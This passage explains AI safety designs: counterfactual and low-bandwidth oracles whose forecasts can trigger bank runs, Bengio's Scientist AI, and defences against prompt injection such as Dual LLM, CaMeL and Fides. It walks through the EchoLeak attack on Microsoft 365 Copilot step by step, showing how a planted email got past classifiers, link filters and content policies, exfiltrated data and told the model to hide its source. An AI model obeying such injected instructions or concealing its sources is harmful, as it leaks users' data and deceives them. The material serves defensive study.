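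- *They may be unrepresentative.* The mathematics assumes that chance alone picks them. Operators who refuse to go without a forecast during a banking crisis will collect scores only in quiet years, and the oracle will have no scored practice on the cases that matter most.
- *Silence can have effects too.* Depositors who are used to a monthly forecast may take a missing one as bad news. The oracle then reports the chance of failure in a world where the forecast disappeared, and that chance may be much higher than 5%.
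- *Repeated questions link the episodes.* If the operators respond to an erasure by putting the same question to a second oracle, the first can anticipate that they will read the second answer. Its best report then includes the effect of that answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again.

The scoring also has to work without human judgement. For an oracle to usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work, somebody must carry out the treatment after an erasure, and the automatic system must record the result. An oracle that could deceive that system could earn rewards without being right.

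### Choosing from a short list

The second remedy is a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which can only pick its answer from a list L that the designers believe to be safe, such as yes and no. Each answer therefore carries at most log₂|L| bits, and a person can check every possible answer before asking the question.

In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, the list L contains companies on a stock exchange, and the oracle is asked which share will do best over the next week. The reward is (|L| − r)/(|L| − 1), where r is the chosen company's rank, so naming the best share earns 1 and naming the worst earns 0. People read every answer, so this design can also handle questions that no automatic system could score. To find out which of several research projects is most promising, a funder could pay for the oracle's choice and for another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much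 better its choice turned out.

Limiting the oracle to a short list of answers does not protect the first bank. Suppose the oracle can only choose between "likely to fail" and "unlikely to fail", earns a point for being right, and causes a run if it chooses the first. "Likely" would be right 99% of the time and "unlikely" 95%, so the oracle scores better by choosing "likely", and that one-bit answer is enough to bring the bank down. Armstrong and O'Rourke call such questions the worst ones to ask. They recommend questions that are *top answer preserving*, meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle speaks. But an operator can check this property only by predicting how people would react to each answer, and those reactions are often uncertain.

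Repeated questions are also a problem. If the reward takes later questions into account, the oracle may give a series of answers that are individually harmless but dangerous together, so each reward has to depend on a single answer. Using several oracles doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to five bits, but a question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. If they can't verify the first half before they have the second, both oracles have an incentive to complete a dangerous ten-bit message. Armstrong and O'Rourke conclude that the best questions break into small parts that someone can check one at a time.

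### Training a predictor without goals

Both of these designs confine a machine that has goals and arrange its rewards so that the goals do no harm. Yoshua Bengio instead wants to train a predictor that never acquires goals. He and his colleagues proposed this "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and LawZero, the non-profit he founded, is developing it. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the available ways of acting). They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

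*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest technical account so far. Language models learn by continuing text that people wrote, and Bengio and colleagues suspect that this gives them human drives such as self-preservation. Their training method therefore begins with *contextualisation*, which would rewrite most text as a record that somebody said something. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward would become a record that the society's FAQ stated this in 2025. Only direct measurements, the results of executed programs and proven statements would enter as facts. In support of this step, LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* cites an Anthropic finding that training on text which mentions undesirable behaviour makes models more likely to reproduce it.

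The predictor then learns to estimate the probability that a claim is true, given all these records. This probability is the *Bayesian posterior*, the result of updating a prior belief on the evidence. Suppose 5% of banks are insolvent, and a blogger accuses 80% of the insolvent ones and 20% of the sound ones. If the blogger accuses a bank, the probability that it is insolvent is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.19), or about 17%. A model that imitated the blogger would repeat that the bank is insolvent. To reach an answer, the system can also generate intermediate statements, such as that the bank's loans have lost value, and have the predictor assign a probability to each. A person can read these statements afterwards.

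The central requirement, *consequence-invariance*, is that nothing in training may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of what its published answers bring about. This rules out both reinforcement learning on real-world results and the vendor's year-long comparison of two bank models. Developers can include observations made after deployment in later training data, but they must treat them like any other records. The predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own forecasts. The requirement covers the developer's training process but not the market, where customers make the same kind of selection if they compare two vendors' published track records and buy from the more accurate one.

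Bengio and colleagues also give a formal version, which requires training to treat a predictor and its relabelled copy alike. The relabelling can be any exchange of possible futures that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the probabilities in the prior. In their example, a number moves one step left or right at a time, and predicting a step to the right makes that step more likely. Left and right are interchangeable, so a predictor that satisfies the symmetry and pushes right at −3 must push left equally hard at 3. Steering the number towards 5 would violate the symmetry, because the predictor would push right at both places, but steering it towards 0 would not. The protection therefore depends on how many symmetries the world has, which they do not analyse. They also have not yet worked out exactly how the formal version relates to the plain rule about training signals.

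The first bank has no such mirror image, since a 5% chance of failure without a run doesn't match a 99% chance with one. Symmetry therefore gives no reason to favour the low forecast. In this design, ordinary code around the predictor, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold, makes the choice. The predictor estimates how likely failure is if the system publishes 5% and if it publishes 99%. The scaffold checks that both forecasts are self-consistent, then picks one by a written rule that people can audit, such as choosing the one with the lower predicted risk of harm.

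A second check, the *guardrail*, compares publishing an answer with withholding it. It blocks the answer if publishing would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by a set threshold or more, where log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) and p is the probability of the harm. For the first bank, publishing 99% instead of nothing would raise the log-odds from −2.94 to 4.60. This increase of 7.54 would exceed any sensible threshold. Publishing 5% would leave the log-odds at −2.94.

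The other banks are harder. Publishing a forecast of 60% for the weaker one would start a run, so the guardrail withholds it. Depositors who know how the guardrail works may then read the silence as a warning and run anyway. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the cautious option and say that other cases need separate analysis. For the bank with the watchful regulator, no forecast is self-consistent, and they suggest that the scaffold can publish the one with the smallest mismatch. In whole percentages that is 49%, but at that forecast the regulator doesn't step in and the bank has a 60% chance of failing. A forecast of 50% would miss the real probability by 40 points instead of 11, but it would cut the risk to 10%. The guardrail would allow 49%, because withholding the forecast would also leave the risk at 60%. The smallest-mismatch rule is wrong here, and although a written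 rule is easier to correct than a hidden goal, someone still has to notice the error.

### What the safety proof assumes

Bengio and colleagues prove that the Bayesian posterior is itself consequence-invariant, so a perfectly trained predictor would be too. Real training stops short of perfection, and their main theorem concerns the imperfect predictors it might produce. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm above a chosen limit over the whole deployment. The theorem states that

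P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band of untrained, randomly initialised predictors with similar training error. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply a band's share. If R is one in a million and C is 10, the probability is at most one in 100,000. If C is a million, the bound is 1 and the theorem gives no protection.

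The proof takes only a few lines of algebra if C is finite, so the case depends mainly on the arguments that C and R are small. The argument for C is that consequence-invariant training provides no signal favouring dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. The argument for R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of 100 users to cause serious harm. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000).

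They present that figure as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But dependence could change the answer greatly. If one misunderstanding about the way vulnerable people write caused all 10,000 errors, the share would be 1%. Neural networks generalise from one case to similar ones, so we should expect related errors. Nobody can currently compute R or C directly. Bengio and colleagues propose searching trained and untrained predictors for dangerous ones, which could refute a claim that R is small but couldn't establish it.

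The argument also leaves out harms that a single mistaken prediction could cause. The run on the first bank is one example, because one forecast of 99% is enough to start it. The proof also doesn't cover honest errors, deliberate misuse, several interacting predictors, or whether the data contain enough information to recognise a hazard.

The theorem has no experimental confirmation. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualisation must achieve but don't provide a complete algorithm, and their claims about accuracy hold in the limit of ample data and computation. The design also rules out starting from an existing language model, although they suggest that retraining one with their method could provide early evidence.

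Another concern is that the predictor may contain knowledge it doesn't express. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. The later paper concedes, however, that a goal-directed process could in principle exist inside the network and give coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process would either show up in the explanations or need many coordinated errors, so the argument again depends on the size of R.

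Critics also point out that frontier companies are improving their models quickly and spending sums that a non-profit would struggle to match, so a safe predictor might arrive after others have deployed far more capable agents. Gwern's argument about tools also applies here, and Bengio and colleagues partly accept it, since they expect people to use the predictor inside agents. They would put the agency in code that people can inspect and have the predictor screen each action. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch while the predictor forecasts the likely consequences. It treats the predictor as one component that still needs independent verification and operational controls. The theorem doesn't cover the agent, and if the predictor underestimates the risk and nothing else catches the error, the agent will install the patch.

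## EchoLeak: text on a screen that sent data out

Unlike an oracle's answer, which does nothing until somebody reads it, an answer in a chat window can have effects before anyone reads it, because a web browser does more with text than display it. In June 2025, Microsoft and the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their organisation's emails and files. An outsider could send an employee one email, and Copilot would later write an answer that made the employee's browser send private data to the outsider's server, without the employee clicking on anything. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711.

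### How the data got out

Before Copilot answers a question, it looks up related material and adds it to the prompt. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, lists the places it searches: the user's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and chat history in Microsoft Teams. Only employees can put questions to Copilot, but anyone can put an email in an employee's mailbox. The attack went through five steps:

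1. The attacker sends an email that contains instructions. It is long and has sections on many ordinary office topics, such as staff leave, so that Copilot's search will match it to many different questions.
2. The employee asks Copilot something about work. The search retrieves the email and places it in the prompt beside private documents.
3. The model follows the email's instructions. It picks out sensitive material from the prompt and writes it into a web address, which it gives as the location of an image.
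4. The browser displays the answer. To show the image, it requests that address, and the private material travels with the request.
5. The attacker's server records the request.

The attack is "zero-click" because nobody has to follow a link, but the employee does have to ask a question that brings up the email. Ravia reports that the email came up for various topics but gives no success rate. Anything in the prompt could leak, including the earlier conversation. A web address of 2,000 characters, with 64 possible characters in each position, can carry 12,000 bits, or 1,500 bytes, which is enough for a password or a few paragraphs of a contract.

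No stored email or file changed during any of this. In the notation of the weather example, F could ignore the model's output m entirely, and the data would still have left. The program needs a second condition, which covers the display. Let E(s, u, m) be everything the display does apart from drawing m, such as sending requests, running scripts or changing the clipboard. The display treats output as *inert* if

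E(s, u, m) = E(s, u, m′) for all s, u, m and m′.

Copilot's chat page failed this condition, because an answer with an image address caused a request that an answer without one did not.

### Four safeguards and why they failed

Microsoft had anticipated such attacks and used a classifier to screen incoming text for prompt injection before it reached the model. The researchers got past it by wording the email as a request to its human recipient, with no mention of AI. Ravia considers such emails inherently hard to detect because a colleague might send very similar instructions in good faith. Ravia adds that there are few good collections of real injections for training a classifier.

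The next safeguard removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers. Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a notation that marks links, images and headings with punctuation. Markdown has more than one way to write a link. The filter recognised the most common one but missed others, and it had the same gap for images. The browser could render all of these forms, so it displayed the links and images the filter had missed.

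A *content security policy* should then have stopped the request. This policy tells the browser which sites a web page may load images, scripts and other material from. Copilot's list for images had about thirty entries, most of them Microsoft services, and the browser refused to contact the researchers' server. But some of the approved services would fetch an outside address on a visitor's behalf. The researchers first found such a service in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but it worked only if the user accepted an invitation. They then found one in Teams that needed no action from the user. OpenAI's agents had reached the internet in a similar way, through a package registry that made outside requests for them.

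As a last safeguard, Copilot named the documents behind an answer, which might have alerted the employee to a strange email. The email included an instruction not to mention it. Because the model wrote these references, an attacker who could instruct the model could also suppress them. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the result would have looked to the victim like a broken link or image.

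A month after the disclosure, Microsoft (2025) published an article that distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely, from deterministic ones, which give "hard guarantees". The article doesn't name EchoLeak, but by its definitions the classifier was probabilistic, and the link filter and content security policy were deterministic. The filter and the policy worked as specified, but the attack used notations and addresses that their guarantees didn't cover.

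### Severity, repair and actual harm

GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists two severity scores out of 10: 9.3 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both organizations rated the effect on confidentiality as high, but only Microsoft counted a small effect on integrity and an effect beyond the vulnerable component. The discoverers write of a "complete compromise of Copilot data integrity", which is an odd description because the attack copied data without altering it.

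Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral date the first repairs to April and the full repair to May, a month before the disclosure. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. A copy of Microsoft's advisory in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) describes the flaw as fully mitigated and not exploited, and a CISA assessment that June also recorded no exploitation. According to Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers. Customers could hardly have checked this themselves, because Microsoft runs the service and the attack left little for a victim to notice.

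The discoverers contradict themselves about whether customers could have prevented it. Ravia writes that, as far as the team knows, no administrator setting would have helped. But according to Aim Security's Q&A page, organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external emails. That setting should have stopped this email, but Copilot could not then have answered questions about anything a client or supplier had written.

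Reddy and Gujral, who worked from public material and did not reproduce the attack, call EchoLeak the first known case in which prompt injection took concrete data out of a production AI system. In a blog entry on the discoverers' report, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) instead calls it an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products. Both descriptions are defensible, because EchoLeak sent data out through a web address, as earlier leaks had, but used a new chain of steps that removed the need for a click. Reddy and Gujral also write that earlier attacks were largely theoretical, with no confirmed breaches. By that standard EchoLeak was theoretical too, because nobody is known to have used it against a real victim.

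### Displays that act on what they show

Copilot had leaked data through its display before. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a 2024 case in which a message with hidden instructions got Copilot to find private data and encode it in invisible characters inside a harmless-looking link. Clicking the link sent the data out. The paper also describes two cases outside Microsoft. In one, the chat service DeepSeek decoded an encoded script from a file and put it on the page. The victim's browser ran the script, which stole the token that kept the victim logged in and allowed the account to be taken over.

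The other involves a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. Terminals display most text as it is, but they interpret certain sequences of characters as control codes, originally for tasks such as changing colours or moving the cursor. An attacker used prompt injection to make a command-line tool's model print such codes. Depending on the terminal, the codes could alter the clipboard or send data out in the lookups that computers use to find a website's address.

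A year after EchoLeak, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) reported another Copilot flaw. The attack began when a user clicked a link to Microsoft's own site, which opened Copilot with the attacker's question already in it. According to SC Media, the browser then loaded an image whose address contained the stolen data while the answer was still arriving. The content security policy allowed the request because it went through Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which passed it on. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* attributes the early loading to a race with the sanitiser, the code that removes dangerous markup. Checking the answer only once it is complete is too late if the browser has already loaded the image.

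| Case | What the victim did | What acted on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot, 2024 | Asked about a message, then clicked a link | Browser, following the link |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Asked a question about work | Browser, loading an image through Teams |
| SearchLeak, 2026 | Clicked a link that opened Copilot | Browser, loading an image through Bing |
| DeepSeek | Had the service process a file | Browser, running a script |
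| Terminal | Used a command-line tool | Terminal, carrying out control codes |

Bing was already on the list of approved image sources that Ravia published in 2025. Microsoft writes that when it fixes a reported flaw, it also looks for variants and protects against the general class. Judging by SearchLeak, this seems hard even for a company that tries. Microsoft labelled the new flaw critical but scored it only 6.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026).

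The underlying mistake is to pass a model's output to another component without adequate checks. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, called this "insecure output handling" in its 2023 list for language model applications and "improper output handling" in the 2025 version. The remedy depends on the component that receives the output. In a web page, a less-than sign begins markup, so the program should replace it with a code that makes the browser display the sign. A terminal needs a filter for control codes, and a database query needs different treatment again. Microsoft classified EchoLeak under an older, more general heading, for software that fails to neutralise special elements in output that a "downstream component" uses. That heading fits well because programmers can decide what the next component does with a dangerous address, even though nobody can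 yet stop a model from ever writing one.

### What each defence leaves open

*Plain text* is the strictest option. The program displays every character literally, so an image address appears as text and the browser requests nothing. The user loses headings, tables and working links. Some programs turn anything that looks like an address into a link or fetch a preview of it, and either feature undoes the protection. The program also needs to remove invisible characters, because a user who copies the text would copy them too. A user could still type an address into the browser if the text gives a convincing reason.

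*Restricted destinations* allow images and links only if they point to approved addresses. EchoLeak showed that this can fail if the filter reads the text differently from the browser, or if an approved site forwards requests. The safest way to prevent the first problem is for the program to convert the Markdown into a list of elements, then discard any link or image that isn't approved, whatever notation produced it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that nobody can practically list all the safe addresses on the web, so an assistant that cites outside sources will always have an incomplete list.

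A stricter version never lets the model write an address. Each retrieved document gets a number, the model cites that number, and ordinary code looks up the link. The request then goes to a site that the organisation already uses. If the prompt contained 32 documents, a citation carries at most five bits. Those bits can still leak if an attacker can see which document the user opened. Microsoft describes the smallest leak of this sort, a single bit that an attacker learns from whether an assistant calls a tool.

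*A content security policy* has the browser check every image, however the model wrote it. It still fails when an approved site forwards requests. Reddy and Gujral recommend a short list of approved sites without wildcards, which are entries that cover every site under a name, such as all of Teams. Copilot's list had several. They also suggest sending permitted images through a relay that accepts only addresses with a valid signature, which would block any address the model made up. A content security policy for images doesn't control which links a user can follow, so it would not have prevented the 2024 leak. It also doesn't protect a desktop or phone app that displays the same answer without a browser.

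*Sandboxed frames* suit output that has to be a working web page, such as an interactive chart. The browser isolates the output in a frame inside the main page and can block its scripts. If the browser allows scripts, it can still treat the frame as a different website, so the scripts can't read the main page's login token. That would have blocked the theft from DeepSeek's users. But the frame can still load images unless a content security policy also applies to it, and it can show a fake login form, which users may fill in because it appears inside a site they trust.

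Reddy and Gujral rate eight defences against each step of the attack. They expect that marking outside text as untrusted in the prompt would help with the earlier steps but would not stop the automatic leak. They expect a strict content security policy to stop it. They ran no experiments, so the ratings are reasoned guesses. Their rating of a list of permitted addresses is hard to follow, because they say it fails against automatically loaded images but prevents the zero-click leak that depends on those images.

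All of these protect only the display. In Varonis' *CoSnitch*, a later attack on Microsoft Copilot, an injected prompt made the assistant collect data from the victim's connected accounts and send it out with its own tool for fetching web pages, so the browser didn't have to load anything from the attacker. Such a tool needs the same restrictions as an image, but they are harder to impose because a tool that can fetch only thirty sites is of little use for research. Willison's collection *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"* includes a 2026 case in which Ayush Paul found a hole in Claude's fetching tool, which Anthropic had designed to prevent such leaks.

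Microsoft relies on the user's consent for actions that it can't make safe in other ways. For example, Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to approve the text and send it. Approval works better here than it would for image requests, because a person can read and judge a draft, but few people could tell what a long web address contains.

### Interfaces built from a catalogue

A *declarative interface* builds the screen from a short list of permitted parts, whereas the defences above remove dangerous parts from a rich format. The model describes what it wants on the screen as data, and the application builds it from its own code. Google released an open format of this kind, A2UI (Agent to User Interface), as a public preview in December 2025. Microsoft's Adaptive Cards, which Teams uses, are an older example. MCP Apps, an extension to the Model Context Protocol (a common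 standard for connecting models to tools), instead lets a tool's developer supply a web page, which the chat application shows in a sandboxed frame. This allows almost any design, while A2UI can show only the parts that the application's developers have permitted.

Suppose the river authority adds an assistant that can show the duty officer a card with a gauge reading and a button for requesting an inspection. In A2UI, the catalogue contains component types such as Card, Text and Button. The model sends a JSON list of components, each with an identifier and a type, and the card refers to its contents by identifier. The reading, say 3.2 metres, can sit in a separate block of data that the text component points to, so the model can later update the number without describing the card again.

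When the message arrives, the application looks up each component type in the catalogue. If the message includes a component that isn't in the catalogue, such as one that runs a script, the application has no code for it, so nothing runs. For a Button, the application creates its own button in its own style and inserts the label as text. The officer then sees a card that looks like the rest of the program.

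The display described so far can be inert, but a catalogue with an Image component that accepts any web address would bring EchoLeak back, because the application would fetch the picture as the browser did. The developers can leave images out, or let the model choose only among pictures that the application already stores. They need to make a similar decision about text, because a Text component that renders Markdown may also load images.

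The button is designed as a return path. Its description includes an action name, here "request inspection", and values to send with it, such as the gauge number. When the officer presses the button, the application sends the name and values back to the agent, where they usually become part of the model's next prompt. The application may also act on them directly, for instance by entering the inspection in a work schedule. In that case, the officer's click changes the protected state using values the model supplied.

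The catalogue guarantees that the button runs no foreign code, but not that its label matches its action. A model could label a button "Request inspection" and attach the action "open gate", and the officer would see only the label. The model could also use a text field to ask for the officer's password, and the request would look more trustworthy than one on a strange web page because the application would draw it in its own style.

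For actions with consequences, the developers can add a more specific component to the catalogue. An inspection button might accept only a gauge number from 1 to 8 from the model. The application uses that number to write the label ("Request inspection of gauge 4") and to make the request, so the label always matches the request. The model then controls only the choice of gauge (three bits), which the officer can read before pressing the button. A misleading sentence beside the button could still lead the officer to request an inspection of the wrong gauge, unless the card also shows the measured readings directly from the database.

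## CaMeL and related designs: one model plans, another reads untrusted text

An assistant that can send email or book meetings can do damage even without a faulty display. It has *tools*, functions that the surrounding software runs when the model requests them. Most such assistants work in a loop, where the model requests a tool, the software runs it and adds the result to the prompt, and the model decides what to request next. If the result is an email from a stranger, the stranger's words can influence the next request. Several designs therefore have one model decide what to do without ever reading outside text, and leave the reading to a second model that has no tools.

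### The Dual LLM pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed the basic version. A *privileged* model takes the user's request and can use tools. A *quarantined* model reads emails and web pages, and the design treats it as an untrusted component. Ordinary code, the controller, passes material between them. If the user asks for a summary of their latest email, the procedure is:

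1. The privileged model requests the email. The controller fetches it, stores it as $VAR1 and tells the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores its answer as $VAR2.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to display $VAR2, and the user reads a summary that the privileged model has never seen.

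An instruction in an email to delete the mailbox can corrupt the summary, but it never reaches the model that could carry it out. Willison lets the privileged model see the quarantined model's answer only if the quarantined model does nothing but sort emails into fixed categories and code confirms that the answer is one of them. With four categories, a hostile email then has at most two bits of influence over the privileged model.

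Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single bug that shows the privileged model untrusted text undoes the protection. Users can also bypass the protection by moving text themselves. A corrupted summary might persuade them to copy encoded text into an attacker's website, or they might paste a stranger's text into a request, and the privileged model trusts the user's requests.

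### One request through CaMeL

Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind found another weakness and built CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning") to address it, as described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025). Willison (2025) explains their main example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

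In CaMeL, the privileged model answers the request by writing a short program in a restricted form of Python. For this request it might look like this:

```
notes    = find_latest_notes()
address  = ask_reader("Bob's email address", notes)
name     = ask_reader("the document Bob wants", notes)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The program is complete before anything opens the notes. An interpreter written for CaMeL then runs it line by line. At each `ask_reader` line, the quarantined model reads the notes and returns a value of the required type, such as an email address. The interpreter attaches labels, called *capabilities*, to every value to record where it came from and who may read it. Because `address` came from the notes, it is untrusted if they are. Before running `send_email`, the interpreter checks a policy written in advance. In Willison's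 account of a similar request, the email is sent automatically if the user already trusts the recipient's address, and otherwise the user has to approve it.

Suppose someone else at the meeting can edit the notes and adds an instruction to forward every file to an outside address. The files aren't forwarded, because the program contains no such step and the quarantined model can't add one. The Dual LLM pattern would also stop this attack. But if the attacker replaces Bob's address with their own, a Dual LLM system sends them the document, since the plan is unchanged and only a value in it is wrong. CaMeL's check catches this, as long as the attacker isn't among the trusted contacts and the user doesn't approve the message without looking.

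The attacker could instead keep Bob's address and change the document's name, so that Bob receives a draft list of redundancies. A policy that checks only the recipient would allow this. A stricter policy could check whether Bob is allowed to read the document, but it would still allow the wrong document to be sent if Bob has permission to read it. The attacker could also replace Bob with another trusted contact. If the user has 64 trusted contacts, the notes control up to six bits through the choice of recipient alone.

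*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) names two kinds of protection. *Control-flow integrity* means that the planner alone determines which functions run, in what order and under what conditions. *Data-flow security* means that untrusted data can't manipulate the arguments of those functions or the values that decide a condition. Separating the models guarantees control-flow integrity, but data-flow security depends on the policies. CaMeL therefore limits the notes' influence to the places where the plan uses a value from them, but it doesn't provide noninterference between the notes and the user's mailbox.

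The division can also improve privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a plan, so a small model on the user's computer could do the reading, and the company that hosts the planning model would never receive the notes. The main burden is writing and maintaining the policies. If they are too strict, users get so many approval requests that they start to accept everything, as the CaMeL paper acknowledges.

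### How Fides combines labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Fides, a Microsoft system. CaMeL's planner writes the whole program at once, whereas Fides calls its planner again after every step and shows it whatever is safe to see.

Each piece of data has two labels. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted". The confidentiality label can be a set of people who may read the data. When the assistant combines two pieces, the result is trusted only if both were, and only people who could read both may read it. Suppose the user, Bob and Carol may read the meeting notes, while only the user and Carol may read the budget. An email drafted from both has the readers

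{user, Bob, Carol} ∩ {user, Carol} = {user, Carol},

so the assistant may not send it to Bob. The conversation has labels as well. In a simple loop, one email from a stranger makes the entire conversation untrusted, much as a program's level drops in the more flexible of Biba's two rules.

Fides avoids this by hiding data selectively. Before a tool's result enters the conversation, code checks the label of each field and replaces any field that would lower the conversation's integrity with a variable name. For example, the planner might receive an email's arrival time but only variable names for its subject and body. It can still pass those variables to other tools or to a quarantined model.

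Code checks two rules before a tool runs. The integrity rule requires an action with consequences to come from a trusted conversation, and the confidentiality rule lets information go only to people allowed to read it. Developers can apply the integrity rule to individual arguments, so that a message's recipient must come from trusted data but its text may come from a web search. The confidentiality rule alone wouldn't stop an injected instruction from triggering an action, but it would limit what the action could leak.

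Sometimes the planner's next step depends on the hidden text. Suppose the user asks the assistant to read three emails and create a calendar entry if one of them proposes a meeting. The quarantined model checks the emails for a proposed meeting, and the planner receives only a yes or no, which is one bit. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading it. Costa and colleagues consider one bit too little to carry an injected instruction, so a policy may permit the action. A stranger can still get a false meeting into the calendar, with a time and title of their choosing.

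Costa and colleagues prove a confidentiality guarantee called *explicit secrecy*, which is weaker than noninterference. It covers data that a tool copies or transforms, but not what an observer can infer from the choice of tools. If the assistant writes to Bob when a secret file mentions a merger and to Carol when it doesn't, anyone who sees which of them received a message learns something about the file. Noninterference would prevent this leak, but Costa and colleagues reject it as too restrictive because in practice the assistant could then do almost nothing publicly visible after reading something secret.

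### Results on AgentDojo

Both teams tested their systems on *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of 97 realistic tasks and 629 security tests for assistants that use tools. It simulates an office suite, a bank, a travel service and the messaging program Slack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the benchmark places malicious instructions where a stranger's text would naturally appear, such as in the body of an email. Code then checks the final state, for example whether money has moved, so no model has to judge the outcome.

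Costa and colleagues ran several planners with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The task figures below are simple averages over the four environments without attacks. The attack counts exclude cases the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored.

| Planner | Policy checks | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple loop | No | 84% | 152 |
| Fides | No | 61% | 21 |
| Simple loop | Yes | 42% | 0 |
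| Variables only, with no way to look inside | Yes | 46% | 0 |
| Fides | Yes | 50% | 0 |

The policy checks stop every attack even with the simple loop. Fides completes more tasks than the simple loop under the same checks, by 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1, a stronger reasoning model. With GPT-4o, though, task completion still falls from 84% for an assistant with no protection to 50%. Costa and colleagues describe the loss as modest, which fits their results with o1 better.

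The zeros also depend on how the researchers labelled the data and counted attacks. AgentDojo supplies no labels, so they marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This guaranteed that the labels were correct for these attacks, whereas a company would have to label its data without knowing where an attack will come from. The researchers also excluded attacks that altered text without changing the assistant's actions or leaking anything, so a false summary doesn't count as a successful attack. They write that almost all attacks succeed against the unprotected loop, which is hard to reconcile with 152 successes when the benchmark has at least 629 combinations of task and attack.

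In the revised CaMeL paper, the system completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended one. The CaMeL and Fides papers used different models and policies, so CaMeL's much better result doesn't show that its design is better. Willison quotes the CaMeL paper's claim that the approach "effectively solves" AgentDojo. This must refer to the attacks, since CaMeL left nearly a quarter of the tasks undone. The *AgentDojo* paper describes its attacks as relatively simple. A cleverly worded email shouldn't matter to a system whose planner never reads it, but an attacker who studies the policies could look for a harmful action they allow.

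### Planning before seeing the screen

AgentDojo's tools have names such as "send email", so a policy can refer to what they do. An agent that operates a computer through its screen has only actions such as clicking on a point, and the same click could log in, delete a file or open a malicious site. These agents normally look at a new screenshot before every action. A planner that isn't allowed to see untrusted content can't look at those screenshots, because any web page on the screen could contain instructions.

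In NOVA, a method from Foerster and colleagues, CaMeL's planner writes the complete program before any model processes the screen, including branches for situations that might arise. NOVA then repeats three operations. A quarantined model describes the current screen. A second call compares the description with a prediction in the plan, such as "a cookie banner is visible", and returns true or false. The interpreter then follows the corresponding branch, and the quarantined model supplies the coordinates for any click. These plans average 213 lines of code and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. Roughly half of a plan covers situations that don't arise in a given run.

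The researchers tested this design on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in browsers, office programs and other applications, and report that it keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. That figure comes from 109 tasks used to compare the design with an unprotected agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5. The protected version solved 62 of them, counting a task as solved if any of five independently written plans worked. With one plan per task, it solved 31, or 28%. To get the higher figure in practice, someone would have to pick the right plan in advance or run several in turn on a computer where a failed attempt may already have changed files. The unprotected agent was also limited to 15 steps per task, which the researchers think explains why it scored 37.7% on the whole benchmark, below the model's published result of 58.1%.

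They also report a relative gain of up to 19% for a small open model, from 24.4% of all tasks to 29.0%, but that counts the best of three plans. With one plan, the protected system would have scored about 22%, slightly below the unprotected one. The results show that a model can plan without seeing untrusted text, which many people doubted. The choice of planning model mattered most. Of nine tried on 17 tasks, GPT-5 did best with 12. CaMeL used about 1.9 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as the unprotected agent. A version based on Fides solved a similar share of tasks but used about 30 times as many, because it sends the whole history to the planner at every step.

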